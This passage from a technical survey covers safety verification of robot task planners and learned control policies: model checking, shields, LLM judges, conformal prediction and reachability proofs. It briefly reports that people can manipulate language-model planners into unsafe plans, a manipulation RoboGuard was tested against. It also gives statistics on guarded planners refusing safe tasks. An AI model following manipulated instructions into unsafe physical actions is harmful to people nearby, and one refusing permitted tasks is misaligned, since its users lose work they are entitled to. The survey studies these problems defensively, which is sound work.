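If a plan passes an exhaustive check, every behaviour of the model obeys the formula. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the real robot may still break the rule if the observed state is wrong or an action's effect differs from the one in the model.

The predicates must be true when the check starts, which is hard to ensure with cameras. Wu and colleagues tested two perception systems on 30 simulated scenes, and the better one was 76.3% accurate. They evaluated their plan checker separately, using scene facts that people had verified by hand, so its record of no hazardous actions does not show how it would perform with its own perception. In another test, the scene facts were incomplete or contradictory, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal, and the checker requested clarification every time. It would probably not do so for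 a wrong but consistent fact, such as "the stove is off" when it is on.

The listed effects also have to be complete, because the checker assumes that an action changes nothing else. If the robot can bump the knob and relight the burner while pouring, but "pour soup into bowl" has no such effect in the model, the check misses the danger. Planning models written by language models need particular care. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports rates of 94% for missing dependencies and 99.5% for incomplete goals in PDDL2.1 models that language models wrote. A planner can solve such a model and return a plan with the correct total duration but steps in an impossible order.

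The rules must also be complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot protect against risks its rules don't cover, and warn that the word "verifiable" may lead people to trust the system too much.

All three conditions must also stay true while the robot works. If the owner relights the stove after the robot has turned it off, the earlier check no longer applies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests shorter plans and a new check before each step, so that the robot relies less on facts that may have changed.

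### State explosion

The kitchen model is tiny because it has few predicates. Each additional yes-or-no predicate can double the number of states. Twenty independent predicates give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 world states, and a two-state monitor raises the maximum to 2,097,152. A program that checks a million states per second could search the product in about two seconds. Searching the world states alone would take 18 minutes with thirty predicates and almost 13 days with forty.

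Complicated rules add to the problem. The Büchi automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. When outcomes are uncertain, some formulas need a different type of automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The simplest remedy is to leave out predicates that do not affect the rule. Without the pot, the kitchen model has six world states instead of twelve. The smaller model keeps every behaviour of the larger one but also allows some impossible ones, such as lighting the stove with a full gripper. If the smaller model satisfies the rule, the larger one does too, but a counterexample in the smaller model may be a false alarm.

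A program can also avoid building the whole model. SPIN generates states as the search reaches them, so it may find a violation early, although a proof must still cover every reachable state. Symbolic methods store large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing each state, and they work best when the model has a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of Bluetooth that analysed models with more than 10¹⁰ states.

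Other remedies solve a smaller problem or give a weaker guarantee. Planning only a few steps ahead keeps each search small. Random sampling can make synthesis faster, but it may fail to find a strategy that exists. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs to estimate the probability of a violation, which provides statistical rather than formal evidence.

### False alarms, missed violations and infeasible plans

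A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a safe plan. The cause is often an error in the model, such as a wrong precondition or a missing effect. If "put down pot" lacks the effect `(not (holding-pot))`, VAL will reject "light stove" because the gripper is still full in the model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) runs VAL on plans already known to be valid and uses the rejections to find errors in machine-written models. The checker can also cause false alarms. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that VAL needs a minimum time gap between certain actions, and rejects valid plans if the user sets the gap too large.

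False alarms can make a robot much less useful. When Wu and colleagues' checker rejected plans without explaining why, the system refused 33.0% of safe tasks. It refused 20.2% when the checker gave explanations that helped the planner correct its plan. A planner with no checker refused 16.5%, so the checker did not cause all of the refusals.

A missed violation is more dangerous than a false alarm because the checker gives no warning. The plan passes, and nobody notices the error until the robot returns to a lit burner or someone smells smoke. The robot's action log may not reveal the error either, since it will list "turn off stove" as completed. An independent measurement, such as the temperature above the stove, can show that the action did not have the effect the model assumed.

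A plan can pass the rule check but still be infeasible, meaning the robot cannot carry it out. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a destination that becomes unreachable because an obstacle has moved. Their system, VeBot, checks each instruction against the current map, testing for instance whether an object is within the arm's reach and whether the robot has enough space to drive forward. If an instruction leads into an unmapped area, VeBot pauses the check, lets the robot explore, and continues with the new map.

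An infeasible step may only delay the task, but it can also create a hazard. If a chair blocks the way to the dining room after the robot has turned off the stove, the soup gets cold. But if the chair blocks the stove while the burner is on, the robot cannot turn the knob and will break the ten-minute part of R1, even though its plan passed the check.

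## Guarding a planner that is a language model

A search planner can include the safety rules in its search, so it never returns a plan that breaks them in its model of the world. A language model writes the plan as text without computing the state after each action. Engineers use language models anyway, because they accept requests in everyday language and can solve some problems that are too large for search. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two search planners on 96 puzzles about stacking blocks and moving objects, with five minutes allowed for each. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while the better search planner solved 53.

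### How often language models produce dangerous plans

A model that is good at planning may still produce dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks written in PDDL. Each task description included the facts needed to recognize a danger but did not name the danger. For the soup robot, a description might list `towel-on-burner` without stating that lighting the stove would then start a fire. A validator with access to the hidden danger conditions counted a plan as safe only if it reached the goal without triggering any of them.

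The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for 28.3%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger, as did more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model avoids danger, regardless of whether its plans work. Before executing each action, the validator makes that action's preconditions true, then checks whether the plan triggers a danger. Across the 23 models, the share of tasks with a safe, working plan was close to the product of the rate of working plans and the rate of avoiding danger. The last column of this table uses that product to estimate how often a model produces a plan that works but is dangerous.

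| Model | Working plan | Avoids danger | Works but is dangerous (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% | 19% |

Among the 18 open models, planning improved greatly with size, but danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57%. The larger Llama model therefore produces a greater number of safe plans than the small one, but also a much greater number of dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. Reasoning raised the share of working plans by 47.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, but lowered it by 9.2 and 21.8 points for two Qwen3 models.

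Models did worse at avoiding danger when the safe plan needed extra actions, and when the danger was a breach of privacy or social norms. A real kitchen also offers many irrelevant actions. When the team added such actions to the descriptions, GPT-5 mini still planned almost perfectly, but its rate of danger avoidance fell by 24.4 percentage points.

The team picked tasks that a panel of seven models found difficult, so the 28.3% is not an estimate for everyday requests. It also queried the commercial models in November 2025, and later ones may do better. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark from October, does not settle whether they do, because the nine models it covers include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which belong to the same generation as those the team queried.

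### Rejecting an action and explaining why

The simplest guard blocks any action that would break a rule and asks the planner for another. An early example is *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024). A language model translates the user's rules into LTL, an expert confirms the formulas, and a program turns them into a state machine like the monitor for R1. The planner, GPT-4, then proposes one action at a time. If GPT-4 proposed "go to dining room" with the stove on, the program would block it, and a language model would add an explanation to the prompt before GPT-4 tried again.

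Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. GPT-4 obeyed the rules in 30 to 38% of runs without them in its prompt, and in 54 to 62% with them. With the guard and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in every run and still completed 98% of the tasks. Without the expert's check, the safety rate was 84% in one set of tasks and 94% in the other, so mistranslated rules led to some violations. The guard also worked on a four-legged Spot robot with up to ten rules, though only on two tasks. The team assumed that the program always had access to the true state.

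Newer planners seem to follow written rules better. In a test by Wu and colleagues, whose household checker appeared in the previous section, adding the rules to the prompt reduced the rate of hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9%, and their full system reduced it to zero.

That system draws its explanations from the steps of the checker's proof. It might tell the planner that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, which can cause sparks, instead of only naming the violated rule. With these explanations, the planner completed 77.3% of the tasks and needed 1.1 corrections on average. With bare rejections, it completed 63.4%. Neither version had any hazardous plans, so the explanations raised the completion rate but had no measurable effect on safety.

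The zero rate of hazardous plans depends on how complete the rules are. Wu and colleagues combined rules written by hand with rules that a language model drafted from safety documents and an expert approved. With only one set, the rate was 1.0% or 11.0%, depending on the set. With the full system and a weaker planner, it was 1.3%. Since the checker enforces the same rules whichever model writes the plan, the rules presumably did not cover the remaining hazards.

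### Deriving the rules from the scene

A guard can also write new rules for each scene. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that starts with general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone" and a map of the objects and places around the robot. A separate language model, which never sees the user's request, goes through the rules one by one and writes LTL formulas for the current scene. If the soup robot's map showed a tea towel on the burner, the model might write `¬light_stove U move_towel`, a rule nobody listed in advance.

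A program then checks the plan against the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as finding a safe plan that stays as close as possible to the user's wishes. But their algorithm either accepts the whole plan or discards it and keeps only the safety formulas, in which case the robot avoids the violation but does not deliver any soup.

People can manipulate language-model planners into producing unsafe plans, and the team tested RoboGuard mainly against such manipulation. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. The quality of the formulas made a large difference. In one group of tests, that share was 4.3% when the rule-writing model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly.

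An accepted plan is guaranteed to satisfy the derived formulas, but these may not match what the designer meant. In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasoning is that the robot should not block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there, but the formula it then writes is `G (goto_doorway → F ¬goto_doorway)`. This only requires the robot to leave eventually, so the robot could stand in the doorway for an hour.

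The map also has to be current. In a test on a real robot, the map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard had no formula about them. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula and blocked the planned approach. Its formulas concern destinations rather than routes, so it can make the same mistake as the checker in GARV's construction-area example.

### A shield that covers every proposal

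A filter that checks only the next action can allow one that leaves the robot unable to avoid breaking a rule later. Suppose the stove has been on for nine minutes and the planner proposes picking up the pot. If lifting the pot and putting it down takes 80 seconds, the one-armed robot can no longer turn the knob in time. The action breaks no rule when it starts, but it makes a violation of R1 certain.

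A shield prevents this by taking future moves into account. To build one, a program solves a game between the robot and its surroundings, as in synthesis, and finds the states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules whatever the surroundings do. When the robot runs, the shield passes actions that keep the robot in those states and replaces the rest. The guarantee therefore holds for any action the language model proposes, even a nonsensical one.

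*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies this method to a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as terrain, slope, obstacles and battery charge. One rule limits the speed on slippery ground: `G (slippery → speed ≤ 3)`.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps each. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a person gave the commands and 560 when a language model did. Explaining past corrections to the language model reduced its total to 356. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three settings. The proof implies zero violations if the simulation matches the shield's model, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

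The shield took only about a tenth of a millisecond per step, but it slowed the robot. In a test with vague or playful commands, its average speed fell from about 11 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 15.

A household shield could restrict the robot much more. If the stove's knob may jam forever, the shield can guarantee the ten-minute half of R1 only by never letting the robot light the stove. As with synthesis, the remedies are another way to cut off the gas or an assumption about how often the knob slips. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise, the rounding of measurements to a few levels, and the physics of foot contact as problems to solve before the shield can work on hardware.

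### Training on a validator's feedback

The guards above correct a planner from outside. Fan and colleagues instead trained the planner itself, using the validator VAL to score its plans. They first trained small open models on correct plans, then had them write several plans for each new problem and made the plans with above-average scores more likely.

VAL sorts the plans into five classes. From worst to best, a plan may be unreadable, break a safety rule, contain an action whose preconditions do not hold, miss the goal, or succeed. A plan in a better class always scores higher. Among plans that break a safety rule, those that get further before the first violation score higher, so a plan that leaves a lit stove at step seven beats one that does so at step four. The program divides the number of the step where the first violation occurs by the length of a known solution, because dividing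 by the length of the model's own plan would let the model raise its score by writing shorter plans.

The team tested the models on 50 new problems in each of four domains. A model with 14 billion parameters broke a safety rule in 0 to 2% of the plans, depending on the domain, and one with 8 billion did so in 0 to 4%. Because these samples are small, the true rate could be almost 6% even with no violations in 50 problems, by the same calculation as for the soup spills. The problems also came from the four domains used in training, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a kitchen with different rules. When the 14-billion-parameter model received the problems in English instead of PDDL, its average violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4.0%.

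Training a planner can make a checker much more useful, though it does not replace the checker. A checker can reject bad plans, but the planner still has to produce a good one. Fan and colleagues put the 14-billion-parameter model in a loop that checks each plan and has the model write a new one if the check fails. Training raised the share of problems solved in this loop from 25.0% to 97.5%, and the trained model usually succeeded at the first attempt.

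### Language models as judges

Some systems replace the formal checker with a second language model that judges whether the plan is safe. This requires no formulas, but some models judge much better than others. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) had six models judge household plans, some of which contained harmful steps. When the models read each plan in one pass, they found between 51% and 96% of the dangerous plans, and at least 90% of their alarms were correct.

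Altaweel and colleagues also built a version that goes through the plan step by step, tracks the changing state, and ignores irrelevant objects. It helped the weaker models find more of the dangerous plans. But three of the stronger models raised more false alarms, flagging actions such as walking towards a bin before throwing anything away. For one of them, Grok 3 mini, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%.

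False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a real home, where dangerous plans are rarer. Suppose a judge catches 95% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If one plan in a hundred is dangerous, the judge raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 plans.

Adding temporal logic to the prompt does not turn a judge into a formal checker. Grigorev and colleagues, whose faulty tea-making formula appeared earlier, give their judge predicates from such a formula and let it move, remove or add steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected plans' similarity to reference plans was 0.183 with the formula and 0.178 without it. Similarity is also a poor measure of safety, because a plan that leaves the stove on may differ from the reference by a single line.

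A judge gives only empirical evidence because its verdict is a prediction without a checkable proof. Zhang and colleagues avoided judges in their benchmark partly because the verdicts can change between evaluations. A detection rate of 96% describes the plans in the test set. An assessor would need a random sample of the plans the robot will face in use to turn that rate into a statistical bound, and a set of plans with deliberately added harmful steps is not such a sample.

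A judge may overlook the same dangers as the planner. In Wu and colleagues' test, the hazardous-plan rate was 11.9% for the planner alone and still 7.6% for a system in which language models reviewed the plans.

Supporters of judges reply that formal rules are often unavailable. Altaweel and colleagues argue that someone has to supply the knowledge such rules require, and that the rules usually transfer poorly to new settings. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of 5,558 samples, uses GPT-4 as its judge, arguing that fixed programmatic rules cannot cover the variety of ordinary language. This is a fair point, since a judge might well object to lighting the stove under a tea towel, which R1 to R4 do not forbid.

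It therefore seems sensible to let a judge reject plans that the formal checker accepts, but never approve plans that the checker rejects. The proof for R1 then holds however bad the judge is, and a poor judge can at worst stop the robot from heating the soup. If the judge finds a real hazard, an engineer can write a new formula for it.

### Asking for help when several options remain

Some mistakes come from unclear requests. If the owner says "put the bowl on the table" and the room has two tables, the robot should ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, which decides when to ask by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks for help if it contains several.

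An engineer first needs calibration examples, which are requests where people have marked the correct option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, so a high score means the model rated that option unlikely. With 99 examples and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose this threshold is 0.75. The set for a new request then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives the coffee table 0.52, the side table 0.40 and the floor 0.08, both tables remain and the robot asks. If the owner had said "the table next to me" and the model had given the side table 0.93, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

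To see why the error target holds, suppose the new request and the 99 examples are sorted from lowest score to highest. If the new request comes from the same mix as the examples, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, its score is within the threshold and the set contains the correct option. This happens with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if there are ties.

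This argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. The argument fails if the engineer calibrates in one home and the robot works in another, if a new user phrases requests differently, or if the company replaces the language model. The examples also have to be typical. If the engineer mostly picks clear requests, the threshold will be too low and the robot will ask too rarely.

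Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over requests and over possible sets of examples. With any one set of 99 examples, the true figure will typically be between about 87% and 93%. It may also be higher for clear requests and much lower for ambiguous ones.

The 90% figure applies to one decision. If the set at each of the eight steps in the soup plan had an independent 90% chance of containing the correct option, all eight sets would do so only 43% of the time. An engineer can avoid this drop by calibrating on 99 whole plans and using the highest score from each.

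"Correct" here means what the person wanted, which may not be safe. If the owner wants hot soup, "light stove" is the correct option even with a tea towel on the burner, so the robot still needs a safety check. A question also helps only if the owner picks the right option. A stricter target leads to more questions, and an owner who has to answer several each time they want soup may start to answer without thinking. With 99 examples, the strictest target that still rules out any options is 1%, which sets the threshold at the largest score among those examples.

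## Proving safety properties of a learned policy

Checking the task plan cannot establish R3. A proof has to cover the policy together with the movement it causes. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the problem using a set of starting states, a network that picks a command in each state, equations of motion, bounded disturbances, and a set of unsafe states. Let X₀ be the starting set, and let Xₜ contain every state the robot could be in after t steps. The robot is safe up to step T if none of the reachable sets X₀ to X_T contains an unsafe state.

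A policy with a single neuron is enough to show how such a proof works. Let d be the distance in metres from the gripper to the owner, who sits still. At each step the policy returns a command u, and each unit of u moves the gripper 0.1 m closer:

```
u  = ReLU(4d − 1.2)
d' = d − 0.1u
```

The gripper starts at a distance d between 0.50 and 0.60 m, and states with d below 0.30 m are unsafe. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the gripper slows down as it approaches and never moves closer once d is 0.30 m.

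### Propagating a set of starts

Simulation follows one starting value at a time, so it cannot cover the infinitely many values between 0.50 and 0.60. Set propagation passes the whole interval through the policy and the equations of motion at once.

The simplest version stores one interval for each quantity. For d in [0.50, 0.60], the input of the ReLU lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does u. The bounds on d' are then 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 and 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. Repeating the step from [0.38, 0.52] gives u in [0.32, 0.88] and a distance in [0.292, 0.488]. The lower bound is below 0.30, so the program cannot prove R3.

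This is a false alarm. The value 0.38 combines the shortest distance, 0.50 m, with the strongest command, 1.2, but the policy gives that command only at 0.60 m. The program stores d and u as separate intervals, so it doesn't keep track of how u depends on d.

To keep the connection, the program can store u as a formula in d. The input of the ReLU is positive throughout the interval, so u = 4d − 1.2. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives d' = d − 0.1(4d − 1.2) = 0.6d + 0.12, and a second step gives 0.36d + 0.192. The program inserts the limits 0.50 and 0.60 only after both steps.

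| Method | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [0.50, 0.60] | [0.38, 0.52] | [0.292, 0.488] |
| u stored as a formula in d | [0.50, 0.60] | [0.42, 0.48] | [0.372, 0.408] |

The separate intervals widen by 40% per step, while the true set shrinks by 40%. Both methods are sound, meaning they include every state the model can reach. A proof with separate intervals would be just as valid, but this method more often fails to find one.

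Splitting the starting set also helps. If the program treats [0.50, 0.55] and [0.55, 0.60] as two problems, even separate intervals give lower ends of 0.332 and 0.35 after two steps, and the false alarm disappears. But splitting takes much more computation when the state has many dimensions, because halving each of twelve dimensions produces 4,096 pieces.

The formula for u was exact because the neuron was active for every start. If d ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, the input x = 4d − 1.2 would range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the neuron would be active for only some of these distances. A program can then enclose the ReLU between straight lines, for example 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 0.2. This is sound but loose, since at x = 0 the bounds allow any u from 0 to 0.2, although the true value is 0. If the result is too loose for a proof, a branch-and-bound search treats the neuron's active and inactive states as separate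 cases. With k neurons that could be in either state, there are up to 2ᵏ cases.

In more than one dimension, the shape of the stored set matters too. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the next step starts from that larger box. This growth is the wrapping effect, which Manganaris and colleagues call a major cause of error in early tools. Newer tools store more flexible shapes. A Taylor model, for instance, is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

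Verification tools still have to trade precision against network size. According to Akinwande and colleagues, tools that propagate sets step by step lose too much precision, while tools that encode the network and the dynamics as one large optimisation problem stay precise but cannot handle large networks. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, links all time steps in one graph to preserve dependencies like the one between d and u, and it splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

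### Playing against the worst disturbance

So far we have assumed that the owner sits still. The one-neuron policy can slow down or stop the gripper, but it cannot make it retreat because ReLU never returns a negative number. If the owner keeps leaning in, the robot will violate R3 wherever it starts. An engineer would want to know whether a better policy could prevent this, and from which states.

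Hamilton-Jacobi reachability answers this by treating the problem as a game. The robot chooses commands to keep the distance large, and an opponent chooses the disturbance, here the owner's movement, to make it small. The result is a value function V, which gives the smallest margin over the rest of the run if both sides play as well as they can. In discrete time it satisfies

V(x) = min( margin(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) ),

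where x is the state, u the robot's command and w the disturbance. If V(x) is at least zero, some policy can keep the robot safe from x whatever the opponent does. In continuous time, this equation becomes a partial differential equation.

Suppose the gripper moves towards the owner at speed v, can change its speed by 2.5 m/s per second, and responds immediately. The owner can lean in at up to 0.5 m/s. If the gripper is also approaching at 0.5 m/s, it needs 0.4 s to brake and then retreat as fast as the owner advances. The gap closes at 1.0 m/s at first and at zero by the end, so it shrinks by 0.20 m. For speeds above −0.5 m/s, the value function is

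V(d, v) = d − 0.30 − (v + 0.5)² / 5.

A gripper approaching at 0.5 m/s is therefore safe only if it is at least 0.50 m away, while one at rest must be at least 0.35 m away. At 0.45 m and 0.5 m/s, V is −0.05, so no policy can guarantee R3.

The same calculation can check an existing policy. The program fixes the robot's commands to the policy's outputs and lets only the opponent choose its actions. If a state is safe in the full game but unsafe in this restricted one, the danger comes from the policy rather than from the robot's limits.

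Most problems have no such simple formula, so the standard method computes V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, the two-dimensional example needs 10,000 values. A gripper with a position and a velocity in three dimensions needs 10¹², and an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10²⁸.

Researchers avoid the grid by training a network to approximate V. Manganaris and colleagues describe two ways to train it. One resembles reinforcement learning and doesn't need equations of motion, but it usually needs a lot of simulated experience. The other penalises the network wherever it violates the differential equation, which takes less data but requires known dynamics. With either method, an approximation error of a few centimetres could make an unsafe state appear safe, so the network would need its own proof before it could support a formal claim.

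### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function whose properties prove something about every run, so that nobody has to compute the reachable sets. To prove safety, an engineer can look for a barrier function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B is also at least zero in the next state.

The run starts where B is non-negative and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the one-neuron policy and an owner who sits still, B(d) = d − 0.30 works. It is at least 0.20 on the starting set and negative on the unsafe set. Whenever d ≥ 0.30, d' = 0.6d + 0.12, so B(d') = 0.6 × B(d), which is non-negative because B(d) is.

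This proof is stronger than the result in the table above because it covers any number of steps from any distance of at least 0.30 m, whereas set propagation covered only two steps from starts between 0.50 and 0.60 m. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a policy's commands while the robot runs, but here the function is used only to prove safety in advance.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system converges to a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For the gripper, V(d) = (d − 0.30)² falls by 64% per step, so d converges to 0.30 m. This convergence alone does not prove R3, because it permits overshooting, which R3 forbids. Under a different policy, with d' − 0.30 = −0.6(d − 0.30), V would fall just as quickly, but a gripper that started at 0.50 m would move to 0.18 m on the first step.

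### Training a certificate and proving it with a solver

Researchers can rarely find a certificate by hand when the network is large and the dynamics are complicated, so they often train a second network to serve as one. Training penalises this second network wherever one of the certificate's conditions fails on a sampled state or run. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the trained network may still not be a valid certificate, either because it is too simple to represent one or because the conditions fail between the samples.

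A solver can check the certificate by searching all states in a given region, not just samples, for one that violates a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, the program adds this counterexample to the training data, retrains the certificate, and repeats the search.

Suppose training on the distances 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 m produces the candidate B(d) = d − 0.35. It is positive on the starting set and negative on the unsafe set. The three training distances lead to 0.39, 0.42 and 0.45 m, all above 0.35, so the candidate passes every test in the sample. A solver would find a state such as d = 0.36, where B is 0.01 but falls to −0.014 at the next distance, 0.336 m. With this counterexample in the data, training has to move the boundary, and B(d) = d − 0.30 would pass.

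The loop may run for a long time without finding a valid certificate. The policy may still be safe, since a more flexible network might have succeeded. Training can use recorded runs alone, but the solver needs equations for the dynamics. A certificate that fits thousands of recorded runs is only empirical evidence of safety until a solver verifies it.

### The largest systems verified so far

An annual competition is a good guide to what tools can prove about a neural network in a control loop. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the same server, which had 64 processor cores and almost a terabyte of memory. The networks in the 12 benchmarks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives the results of three tools on some of the harder problems.

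| System | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 neurons | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Wheeled vehicle reaching a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | Proved, 7 min | Proved, 2 min | Not proved |
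| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 × 64 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The quadrotor is the largest system in this group that any tool verified. The proof covers five seconds of flight, in which the policy makes 50 decisions. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the ranges of starting positions and velocities were a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original six-dimensional volume.

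Problems with few state variables can also be hard to verify. The docking problem has four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and it remained unsolved for another year. Simulated runs looked stable, while CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably. Frequent decisions also make verification harder, because each one adds error to the set. In a problem about balancing a pole on a cart, with a decision every 0.02 s, CORA succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in every dimension.

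The obstacle-avoidance results suggest that engineers should think about verification before they train a policy. CORA verified a policy trained on small sets of states about 180 times faster than one with the same architecture trained on individual states.

The result can also depend on details of the model, such as the controller's timing. Three tools modeled a pendulum controller as issuing a new command every 0.05 s and proved that it keeps the pendulum within its limits. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. A proof for the soup robot would similarly have to model the 0.4 s during which the policy receives no new image.

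Progress between 2025 and 2026 was mostly in run time. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The tools proved, disproved and left undecided essentially the same problems in both years.

Outside the competition, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions. The method keeps only the simplest terms of each Taylor model, so memory grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and it runs on graphics processors. It also penalises large reachable sets during training. The paper tests the method on quadrotors and on pushing objects, including with a real robot. When the robot plans a push, however, the reachable set covers only one chosen sequence of actions, and the equations of motion are a trained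 network. The result is formal evidence about that network, and it applies to the real object only if the network predicts the object's movement well enough.

### Why these proofs do not cover camera-driven VLAs

For a policy that takes camera images as input, the program needs an equation that gives the image for each state. No such equation exists for a kitchen, because the image depends on the light, the steam from the soup, the owner's clothes and everything else in view, and a state made up of positions and speeds includes none of these.

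In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the state. They train it to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the policy, so that the policy acts on the generated image much as it would on the real one. A tool can then propagate sets of states through the image-generating network, the policy and the equations of motion.

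The tests used four simulated problems with at most four state variables, greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, and small four-layer policies. Each proof covered 20 steps, which is 0.4 s of balancing a pole or 2 s of braking a car. After about 13 minutes of computation on each of these two problems, the tool left 8% of the starting set undecided for the pole and 56% for the car. The image and policy networks caused about 67 to 78% of the looseness on average, depending on the problem.

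The proofs hold only for the drawn images. In the braking problem, runs with the drawing network differed from runs with the real images by an average of 4.5% of the range of each state variable, and the proof does not account for this difference. Geng and colleagues also expect the drawing network to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting, both of which are normal in a kitchen.

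Contact is also hard to model. When the gripper touches the bowl, the forces change abruptly, and small differences in friction determine whether the bowl slips. A reachable set may include states where the gripper has touched the bowl and states where it hasn't, and the program has to track both cases. Manganaris and colleagues observe that set propagation relies on highly accurate, deterministic models and has mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

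The size of the network is another obstacle. The quadrotor's policy has about 9,000 parameters, while the vision-language model in the first Helix robot had 7 billion. Many tools also support only fairly shallow networks with simple neurons like the ReLU. VLAs use transformers, which multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so straight-line bounds quickly become loose. Some VLAs also produce an action by refining random noise over several passes, so a proof would have to cover every pass and every possible noise value.

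Even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of defining the set of inputs to check. For the one-neuron policy, the starting set is d in [0.50, 0.60], but nobody has a formula for "all images that this camera could take in this kitchen". A program could take one photograph and allow every pixel to vary slightly, but a small turn of the camera would produce an image outside that set. If the program allowed all pixel values, almost all of the images would be noise, and a violation on one of them would not be evidence about how the robot behaves in a kitchen. The camera-based policy also accepts instructions in ordinary language, which raises the same problem for sentences.

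### Proving a smaller part of the system

Some projects in 2026 therefore prove safety properties of a smaller component. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the policy in two. A large model (the VLA SmolVLA in one version) takes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines these numbers with distance-sensor readings and picks the action. The verifier examines only the small network.

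The safety rules forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close. The verifier looks for regions of the small network's inputs where the network satisfies these rules for every possible output of the large model. In those regions, even a completely wrong output from the large model cannot cause a forbidden action. Outside them, a run-time check replaces any forbidden action.

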